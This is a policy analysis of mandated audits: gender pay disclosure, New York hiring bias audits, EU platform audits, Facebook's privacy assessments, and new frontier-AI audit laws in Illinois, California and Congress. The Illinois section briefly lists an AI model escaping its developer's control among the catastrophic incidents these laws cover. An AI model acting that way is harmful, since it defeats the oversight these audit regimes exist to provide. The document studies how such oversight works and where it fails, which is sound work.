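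A 2006 law in Denmark required firms to produce separate wage statistics for men and women. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) found that the law reduced the pay gap by two percentage points, or 13% of its previous size. Most of the reduction came from slower growth in men's pay.

Suppose a firm pays men 100 kroner an hour on average and women 85, a gap of 15%. Without the disclosure law, everyone would get a 5% rise, so men would earn 105, women would earn 89.25, and the gap would still be 15%. With the law, women get the same rise but men get only 2.6%. Men now earn 102.6 and the gap is 13%, although women earn no more than they would have without the law. The firm could also have reached 13% by giving men the full rise and paying women 91.35, and anyone who saw only the gap could not tell which it had done.

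The law succeeded if its purpose was to make pay more equal, but it did much less to raise women's pay. According to Columbia Business School, wages for both sexes continued to rise, so men were not generally taking pay cuts. In a 2019 version of the study, Bennedsen and colleagues found that the law lowered firms' total wage bills. Productivity also fell, so firms' costs relative to output were not lower, and profits were unchanged.

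An employer could improve its bias audit results in the same way. If its software selects 40% of men and 30% of women for interviews, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. If the employer then lowers the men's rate to 32%, the ratio rises to 0.94, but the software still selects only 30% of women. A reader could spot this by comparing the selection rates with the previous year's, if the old report was still online.

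Other companies have improved their figures but little else. Fung and colleagues describe factories that reduced their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it, and warn that surgeons may avoid the sickest patients when death rates are public. Ho and colleagues cite a study that concluded that, for similar reasons, report cards on heart surgery had made society worse off.

### Four features that help

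The restaurant grades and the mine-safety reports shared four features. Readers could compare one company with another. They could hurt a bad performer by eating elsewhere or selling its shares. The information reached them when they were deciding whether to do so. It was also hard to falsify, because public inspectors had recorded the violations.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, tested the effect of displaying official hygiene scores on Yelp. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell 12% relative to restaurants with better scores. A prominent alert on the worst performers' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to get another. The city already had the scores, so the difference came from where and how customers saw them.

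It is harder to measure how much accurate figures matter, because neither the restaurant study nor the mining study had a comparison group that was free to report false ones. The pollution audits in Gujarat are better evidence, because false readings became much rarer once plants could no longer choose their auditors and the auditors faced rechecks. A penalty for false reports would help only if there were a real chance of detecting them.

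| | Restaurant grades | Mine-safety reports | New York bias audits | European platform audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can readers compare companies? | Yes, by letter grade | Yes, by violations of federal rules | Partly, because auditors calculate ratios differently | Hardly, because criteria differ |
| What can the intended reader do? | Eat elsewhere | Sell shares | Not apply | Leave the platform |
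| When does the information arrive? | At the restaurant door | In reports investors already read | When an applicant finds it on a website | Once a year, in a separate report |
| Who guards against false figures? | County inspectors | Federal inspectors | Nobody rechecks them routinely | Regulators get the full report, but nobody routinely repeats the tests |

These features come from a small number of cases, so they are only a rough guide. But both algorithmic audit laws do poorly on most of them.

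### A job applicant and a platform user

Suppose a Black woman is applying for 40 office jobs, and one employer's audit reports an impact ratio of 0.78 for Black women. To interpret it, she has to know what the ratio measures, that 0.8 is a common benchmark, and that the data may come mostly from other employers. Even if she understands all this, she can only decide whether to apply, and if she doesn't, she can't get the job. The employer loses one application out of perhaps several hundred and can't tell that the audit put her off, whereas a restaurant with a C grade can see that it has fewer customers.

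Fung and colleagues describe a similar problem with hazardous chemicals. American employers must give workers data sheets about the chemicals they handle, but one study found that workers understood only about 60% of the information. Those who understood it often found it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to use something safer. People looking for a job could not see the sheets.

A platform's audit is even harder for an ordinary person to use, because the useful information is in the separate conclusions on each duty. A parent whose children use five platforms might have to read about 350 conclusions every year. This is Ben-Shahar's accumulation problem, and better writing would not solve it.

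A single letter grade for each platform would be shorter, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give child safety compared with, say, clear terms of service. Phillip Leslie, one of the researchers on the restaurant study, warned that such grades work less well when people want different things, according to Stanford GSB (2005). People disagree about what a platform should remove, while nearly everyone wants a clean kitchen. Leslie also thought companies might pursue the graded criteria even if they were the wrong ones.

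A grade for one duty would be more practical. For example, an app store could show parents an independent grade for a platform's protections for children when they are deciding whether to download the app. The platform could then measure how many downloads it lost as a result.

### Readers with more power

Audits can change what companies do even if applicants and users never read them, as long as someone with more influence does. American mortgage lending is a good precedent. A 1975 law, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires banks to publish figures on their lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Few borrowers look at these figures when choosing a bank. But community groups have used them to build public cases against particular banks, and regulators consider a bank's lending record when deciding whether to let it merge. Fung and colleagues report that banks tended to improve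 their lending before applying to merge.

Bias audits also compare outcomes by race, so civil rights groups and unions could use them in much the same way, especially if the city kept all the audits in one place. These groups could not easily collect the data themselves, which further weakens the argument that specialists don't need mandated disclosure. However, a New York employer rarely needs the city's approval for anything as valuable to it as a merger is to a bank.

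Employers may be better placed than job applicants to pressure hiring software vendors. An employer can compare several vendors before signing a contract, and a vendor that loses a large sale will want to know why. Fung and colleagues found this pattern with chemicals, where manufacturers choosing suppliers used the hazard information more than workers did. But an employer mostly wants to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, so it might be satisfied with a flattering audit. It would also need separate results for the version of the tool and the kind of job it had in mind.

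Investors have reason to care about European platform audits because breaches of the Digital Services Act can lead to large fines. But they currently learn little from a negative overall opinion, since almost every platform gets one. Lawmakers could adapt the mining rule to require listed platforms to notify investors within four days of a negative conclusion on a particularly serious duty, such as protecting minors. The same rule would probably achieve less for hiring audits, because one low impact ratio is unlikely to affect a large employer's share price.

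An insurer that covers employers against discrimination claims could charge them more if they use software with poor results. It would have money at stake and the expertise to read an audit properly. This is speculative, because none of the studies above tested whether insurers have any influence. An insurer could also require a confidential audit before offering cover, so Ben-Shahar's argument works best when the reader is an insurer.

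Journalists can bring an audit to a much larger audience, but they may emphasize the wrong number. When American factories had to report their toxic pollution in pounds, journalists named the "worst" polluters by weight, even though some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. Some companies then focused on cutting the weight of their emissions instead of the risk to health. A headline that most platforms had failed their audits would be accurate but similarly misleading, and might encourage companies to meet whichever duties were easiest.

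Regulators have more power than any of these readers and can use it without publicity. European regulators already receive the complete audit reports, but New York's enforcement department would first have to find the audits.

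## Do regulators and companies act on audit findings?

Regulators have seldom acted on the findings of algorithmic audits. There is no public sign that New York City has fined an employer under its hiring law. The European Commission has fined one large platform, X, but it opened that case before X's first audit began. Companies do make some of the fixes that auditors recommend, at least the simpler ones.

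### An audit of the enforcers

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's first two years of enforcement, July 2023 to June 2025, and called the agency's system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reported that the agency received only two complaints about hiring software in those two years. A spokesperson had told Columbia News Service in September 2024 that there had been none, so both probably arrived in the last nine months or so of that period. By comparison, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Worker Protection Metrics* shows that the agency's labour office recorded 2,494 complaints in 2025, 734 of them about the laws that protect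 delivery workers. Unlike a delivery worker, who can see that an app has underpaid, a rejected applicant seldom knows that software played any part.

Some complaints may never have reached the agency. The Comptroller's staff tested 311, the city's telephone line for questions and complaints, by calling about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. RiskTemplate reports that there were 12 calls. Three reached the agency, eight went to the state labour department, and on the other call the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. But lost calls cannot be the main reason the agency received only two complaints in two years. If three-quarters of all complaints went missing, those two would imply about eight attempts in a city of more than eight million people.

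The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits.) One company can account for several violations, so the 17 may involve fewer than 17 companies.

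The way the agency picked the 32 companies is more revealing than the gap between one and 17. It took the names from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so every company it checked had made some effort to comply. An employer that relied on scoring software but posted no audit could not have been in the review. The Comptroller's staff looked for such employers in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints that named the makers or users of hiring tools.

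The agency had a written "Enforcement Workbook" and could ask the city's technology office for expert help, but according to DLA Piper it used neither when it decided whether companies had broken the law. The agency preferred an "education-first approach". Six months earlier, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The lack of expertise and resources is a fair complaint about how the city designed the law, but it doesn't explain why the agency didn't use the technology office's help.

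The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The agency accepted ten and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, training for staff, a record of each complaint from arrival to outcome, closer reviews of bias audits, and more use of interviews and software demonstrations. According to Timko and Schmidt, it would not:

- research why so few people complain
- set up a process for finding violations without complaints
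- fully investigate the possible violations that the Comptroller had found, though it might look into some of them.

In its defense, the agency said that its resources were limited and that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second point is weak because the agency had examined only employers that had posted audits, and it rejected the recommendations most likely to produce evidence about the others.

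### Enforcement since the Comptroller's report

Enforcement has become easier since then. Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the New York City agency at the start of 2026. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), from May, reports an authorised staff of 561, the most in the agency's history, though only 409 of the posts were filled. By October he was stressing the enforcement of existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to make a list of their hiring tools.

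Levine's testimony lists actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, a used-car dealer and several employment agencies, but none under the hiring law, Local Law 144. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) was still warning employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. A commissioner naturally mentions his largest successes, such as the $5 million that the agency won from three delivery apps, so he could have left out a $1,500 penalty. He probably would have mentioned a serious campaign. Predictions of stricter enforcement come largely from law firms and consultancies, which sell advice on how to prepare for it.

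The City Council has focused more on studies and oversight structures than on penalties. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the agency to receive complaints and recommend action, but the office could not impose penalties itself.

The Comptroller can't make the city keep its promises, and the city's response to an earlier audit by the same office suggests progress may be slow. That audit, in 2023, criticised how city agencies governed their own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the recommendations. The city still had no complete list of the AI tools its agencies used.

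### A company's reply to its auditor

After a critical audit, a European platform must adopt a written plan called an audit implementation report. For example, an auditor might find that a platform takes ten days to handle reports of illegal content in Polish and recommend hiring more Polish-speaking moderators.

1. The auditor delivers its report, with a negative conclusion on this duty and the recommendation.

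2. In its implementation report, the platform says how many moderators it will hire and by when, or explains why it will buy translation software instead.

3. The platform sends both documents to the Commission and its national regulator, and later publishes them.

4. A year later, the next auditor examines the same duty and can see whether reports in Polish still take ten days.

Nobody has to approve the platform's plan, and the platform faces no separate penalty for breaking a promise in it. The Commission can use the plan as a lead or as evidence, but it would still have to prove that the platform had breached the Act. The procedure therefore relies on a company's reluctance to give a bad answer in public. That reluctance did not stop X from refusing its auditor's advice on systemic risks without offering an alternative.

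Still, the procedure creates a record that New York lacks. If the platform promises 40 moderators and hires five, anyone who reads next year's audit may be able to tell. A New York employer that sees an impact ratio of 0.6 for Black applicants doesn't have to tell anyone what, if anything, it did in response.

### Auditors' opinions and the Commission's findings

In the best-documented cases, auditors did not find breaches before the Commission did, which suggests that audits are not a good source of leads for it.

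The Commission's €120 million fine on X was for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, summarises them. X's paid blue checkmark misled users and exposed them to impersonation scams. Its public archive of advertisements was opaque and unreliable. And X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* gives the share of the fine for each. X's two auditors had reached these conclusions on the same duties:

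| Breach | Fine | FTI Consulting (2024) | BDO (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive blue checkmark | €45 million | Negative on manipulative design | No conclusion |
| Researchers' access to data | €40 million | Positive | No conclusion |
| Archive of advertisements | €35 million | One positive, two positive with comments | No conclusion |

FTI agreed with the Commission about manipulative design but passed X on the duties that account for €75 million of the fine. The Commission had announced its preliminary findings a month before FTI finished, so FTI's negative conclusion was not new and the audit cannot have prompted the case. The Commission might have used the audit as supporting evidence, but on two of the three breaches it would have helped X.

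An auditor who disagrees with the Commission may still be right, since the EU's courts can overturn the Commission's decisions. But an auditor could easily have tested the researchers' complaint. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes X's procedures for giving researchers access as full of obstacles. An auditor could have asked a few academics to apply and recorded what happened.

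TikTok's auditor, KPMG, reached no conclusion in the first audit on the duty to protect minors, which the Commission was already investigating. In February 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, because of features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations, and that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm to users, including children. TikTok can contest these findings before any final decision. The investigation had by then taken two years, during which parents and researchers had no verdict from the audit. An auditor could have given one, since another platform's auditor faulted that platform for endless scrolling in 2025.

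The pattern at Meta is similar. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly hard to report illegal content and did not let users properly explain their appeals against moderation decisions. Facebook's first auditor, EY, had withheld its conclusions on several moderation duties because of the Commission's investigation.

No audit could have prompted these cases, because the Commission opened all of them in the first months after the Act took effect, before any auditor had reported. Cases opened from 2026 onwards will be a fairer test, since the Commission will then have two or three years of reports to draw on. It would help if each decision stated whether an audit had contributed to it.

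The Act also requires audits after some breaches. If a company breaches a duty that applies only to the largest platforms, such as the duties on advertising archives and researchers' access, Article 75 requires it to draw up an action plan, which must include a further independent audit of whether it has carried out the plan. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, X had 90 working days to deal with its breaches of these two duties and 60 to say what it would do about the checkmark. This kind of audit looks more promising than the yearly one, because the auditor has a short list of promises to check and the Commission is waiting for the result in a case it has already opened.

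### Facebook's privacy assessments

The United States required audits of a large platform long before Europe did. The FTC had accused Facebook of misleading users about their privacy, and under a 2012 settlement the company had to get an outside assessment of its privacy controls every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. According to the Daily Herald, the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process.

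PwC's three assessments of Facebook all reached the same favourable conclusion, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The third, covering the two years to February 2017, found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". By then, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's campaign, had harvested the personal data of 87 million users, as the privacy group EPIC (2018) pointed out when it obtained a redacted copy of the assessment. Facebook had known about the harvesting since 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC, or whether PwC found out and did not tell the FTC (Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* raises both possibilities).

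PwC might have reached the same verdict even if it had known. It based its opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", meaning Facebook's own description of its controls. Suppose a company's programme requires staff to check that every app has a privacy policy before it can collect users' data. An assessor samples 50 apps, finds that staff checked them all, and concludes that the control works. If one of those apps then sells its data to a political consultancy, users lose their privacy even though the control worked as the company described. EY's audits of Facebook under European law, which relied on "management's definition" of unclear terms, have the same weakness.

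An assessor who promises only reasonable assurance will miss some things, but PwC did catch something. Its first report, which the FTC received in 2013, included a caveat about the makers of phones and other devices, some of whom could retrieve personal information even about users' friends who thought they had barred such sharing. MLex observes that the FTC cannot claim it was never warned. The practice became widely known only in 2018, when journalists reported it. A better auditor would not have been enough, because someone at the FTC also had to read the caveat and pursue it.

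The FTC opened an investigation only after the press reported the Cambridge Analytica story in March 2018, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The new settlement kept the assessments but requires the assessor to gather and test evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers assert. It also lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, had told reporters that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

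### An audit that no law required

Some audits have worked without a mandate or a regulator. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies people in photographs as male or female. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

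Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
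| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit improved greatly, though IBM's error rate of 17% was still very high. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates about as high as the named companies had at the start. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the publicity mattered. Amazon and Kairos were tested only once, so they may have been improving too, from even higher error rates. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, and could have tuned their software to do well on similar ones.

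This audit had most of the features that legally required audits lack. The auditors chose the companies, which had no say in the method. The test measured how often each product was wrong, and readers could easily compare competitors. But the auditors could run this test only because the companies sold access to their software online. Outsiders can't buy access to a bank's hiring system, and researchers can't see what TikTok recommends to real 13-year-olds. A law may be the only way to give outsiders access to such systems, even if it is not the best way to choose the auditor.

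*Gender Shades* is also famous partly because it succeeded, so it may make public audits look more effective than they usually are. *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, surveyed audits by academics, journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. It attributes the difference to the audits' design, methods and institutional context. A careful academic study that names no product and reaches nobody with power over the company is likely to be cited without changing what the company does. Mandated audits should therefore have an advantage, since they name the company and, in Europe at least, go straight to a regulator.

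### Ritual and symbolic compliance

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, asked in *The Audit Society* (1997) why Britain had started to audit hospitals, universities and many other institutions with so little evidence that the audits worked. He argued that an audit that fails as an investigation can still succeed as a ritual, because it reassures people that somebody has checked. Auditors find it hard to judge whether doctors treat patients well, so they check the hospital's own system for monitoring its doctors. The hospital may then treat the audit as paperwork, separate from its real work, or change that work to produce the records that auditors like. When an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing.

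The Facebook assessments fit Power's account closely. PwC examined the controls more than what happened to users' data, the verdicts were reassuring, and the scandal led to more assessments. EY's audit of YouTube's risk assessment also fits, since it mostly confirmed that YouTube had followed a process. The overall opinions on European platforms don't fit, because nearly all of them were negative rather than reassuring. The reformed pollution audits in Gujarat don't fit either, because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions once auditors began to report truthfully. Power's account describes something that often goes wrong with audits, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that better rules can prevent it.

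The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. Employers created anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and special offices, whether or not these changed who got hired or promoted. Edelman called these symbolic structures. She argued that courts then began to accept them as evidence of compliance, so employers had in effect helped to write the law that bound them. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such structures as relevant without asking whether they worked.

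Her account fits the European audits better than Power's does. Facebook's auditor accepted the company's own 72-hour limit for deciding complaints. If regulators and courts also accept that limit because everyone uses it, Facebook will have settled what the law means by "timely". That has not happened so far. The Commission fined X over its advertising archive even though FTI had passed the archive, so in that case it did not defer to the company's compliance efforts.

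Power and Edelman both explain why organisations comply only superficially. Neither account fits New York's employers well, because most of those that researchers checked posted nothing. For the employers that the law covers, the simpler explanation is that they were unlikely to be caught.

Edelman's theory may soon face a direct test in Connecticut. Cunningham and Witt explain that a state law taking effect in October 2027 does not require employers to audit their hiring software, but lets courts and the state's human rights commission consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims. An employer accused of discrimination could then produce an audit with good impact ratios. A judge might ask whose applicants were in the data, who chose the auditor and how many people's race was unknown, but if Edelman is right, many judges will be satisfied by the mere fact that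 an audit took place.

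## What do the new audit laws for frontier AI developers require?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of the companies that train the most powerful AI models. The auditors will check whether each company follows the state's rules and its own safety plan. They will not have to judge whether the plan is good enough or whether a model is safe. A bill in Congress would give that job to a second outside body. California has passed laws to vet and register AI auditors, but these don't require any company to hire one.

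### Which companies Illinois will audit

The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

This is a much firmer test than the one in New York's hiring law. A private company might not publish its revenue or the computing power it used, but few companies come near both thresholds, and those that do attract a lot of attention. From January 2027, each large developer must also register with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those registered. The penalty for operating without registering is $1,000 a day. A developer could still wrongly decide that it is exempt,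 but people would probably notice if a well-known company were missing from such a short list.

The revenue test misses companies that spend heavily before they sell much. A start-up with $100 million in yearly revenue could spend $3 billion on training a very powerful model and not need an audit.

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. That leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

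### Auditing a company against its own plan

The safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. This means a serious risk that its model will contribute to killing or badly injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The Act covers particular kinds of incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

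The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the Act does not specify what level of danger is too high or how strong the safeguards must be.

Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test its models for weapons risks every three months, but the tests take place every four months. A second developer promises only to "assess biological risks as appropriate", and its own staff run one short test a year. The auditor would have to report that the first developer departed from its framework, but might find no departure by the second. The Act also allows penalties for developers that don't follow their own frameworks, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it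 publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Facebook's privacy assessments had the same weakness. There is still a reasonable case for starting this way, because experts disagree about how safe an AI model needs to be, but an auditor can find out whether a promised test took place. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that developers follow their frameworks. The Illinois audit should at least make it harder for developers to ignore the frameworks they publish.

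The audit also covers the rest of the Act's section on frameworks. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

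That last rule could bring an auditor closer to assessing safety. If a developer announced that its model could not help anyone make a pathogen, and its own tests suggested otherwise, the auditor would have good grounds to report a violation. But many European platform auditors have been cautious, so frontier auditors probably won't interpret the rule this boldly.

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend any improvements. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. It must also list the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed, so readers should be able to spot very thin testing. Unlike a European platform, the developer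 does not have to respond to the recommendations.

### Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor may see

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are much less settled for AI safety than for company accounts.

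The Act does not limit how long an auditor may stay or stop a developer from replacing one it finds too critical. It also doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly have one. It is less clear whether a firm would have one if it earned $300,000 a year for the audit and $3 million for testing the same developer's models. Illinois has no equivalent of the European limit on selling related services.

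Illinois developers must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything they have published. A nearly identical clause in the proposed federal law also lists records, staff and systems. Because the Illinois clause doesn't mention staff or systems, a developer there might argue that it can hand over documents without letting the auditor interview its engineers or test a model.

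Developers may also ban auditors from taking notes or copying documents and require them to do all their reading on the premises. These restrictions are reasonable because a detailed account of how to get around a model's safeguards could be dangerous if it leaked. But without notes, an auditor has little evidence to show anyone who later asks how it reached its conclusion. The inspections that improved American financial audits depended on that kind of evidence.

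### A report the state may not see in full

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Illinois Attorney General. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

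European regulators receive the complete version of a platform's audit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Illinois Act gives state officials no explicit right to an unredacted report. It lets them request access to the report "with redactions". It also exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some. The developer must keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, and the Attorney General could probably demand it in a lawsuit.

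The difficulty for officials is knowing when to sue. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer skipped a test of whether its model could attack power grids, and the developer redacts the subject of the test on security grounds. Officials would see only that the developer missed one evaluation. They couldn't tell how serious the lapse was, and they have no clear right to read the redacted text.

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the maximum fine under the Digital Services Act would be 6%, or $30 million. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum first fine in Illinois would be 0.005%.

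Even so, an unfavorable audit matters more in Illinois than in New York, because in Illinois a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law.

### California will vet auditors but not require audits

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organisations". These will be auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider the auditors' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, though those companies may pay the auditors at market rates.

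The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work and must keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years. They must tell the client what they did not assess and where they lacked access. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

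Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 includes an explicit provision that no one has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to develop or use AI. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the system "voluntary". An auditor on the register reports to its client, and AB 1405 does not require the client to publish the report.

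California's legislators removed some stronger provisions before passing these laws. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for auditors, one for basic legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The final law only requires the agency to consider existing standards when it sets its criteria. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The version that passed bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

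The laws may still matter if California later requires audits, because the state would already have a list of auditors and some rules for them. Other states are considering similar systems, and DLA Piper reports that Virginia has told its officials to study whether one would be feasible.

### One body to check compliance, another to judge safety

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would separate two jobs that people often confuse. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House, and Congress has not passed it.

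The first outside body would be a compliance auditor, much like the one in Illinois, that would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The bill would cover developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, so it would include the start-up that the Illinois law leaves out. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, making it harder for developers to pass an audit by promising very little.

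The second would be an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. It would assess whether the framework, the developer's management and its safeguards were adequate. This would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. In the earlier example, the compliance auditor might pass the developer that promised to assess biological risks "as appropriate", but the verification organisation could report that one short test a year was not enough.

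The process would work like this:

1. At least every six months, the verification organisation sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time.

2. The developer has 14 days to tell the organisation what it will do about any recommendations.

3. Within another seven days, the organisation gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.

4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes the report with redactions.

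If the organisation believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Officials could also order an extra assessment to see whether someone else reaches the same findings, but unlike the rechecks in Gujarat, these assessments would not be routine.

The hardest part would be deciding what counts as adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On the simplest reading, a model with benefits worth $10 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected cost is $1 billion. If the chance were 1 in 50, the expected cost would be $20 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability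 precisely enough to be sure which case applies, so two honest organisations might easily disagree. A developer could also help its case by predicting enormous benefits.

Officials could see the verification organisation's full report and its supporting materials. The bill is less consistent about the compliance audit report. One clause gives officials the redacted version, but another requires developers to send the Department of Commerce an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

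A developer that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. However, the fines related to the adequacy assessment are mainly for obstructing it, failing to respond or misrepresenting the results. The bill doesn't specify when a developer must carry out a recommendation, leaving that to later regulations.

### Europe tests the model and audits the service

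The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test their own models and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too.

The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer has searched for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call, and found none. This second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help increase their number.

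The European evaluation is almost the reverse of the Illinois audit. The evaluator examines what the model can do but does not decide whether the company has kept its promises. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The detailed results go to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge them, and the public may see only a summary.

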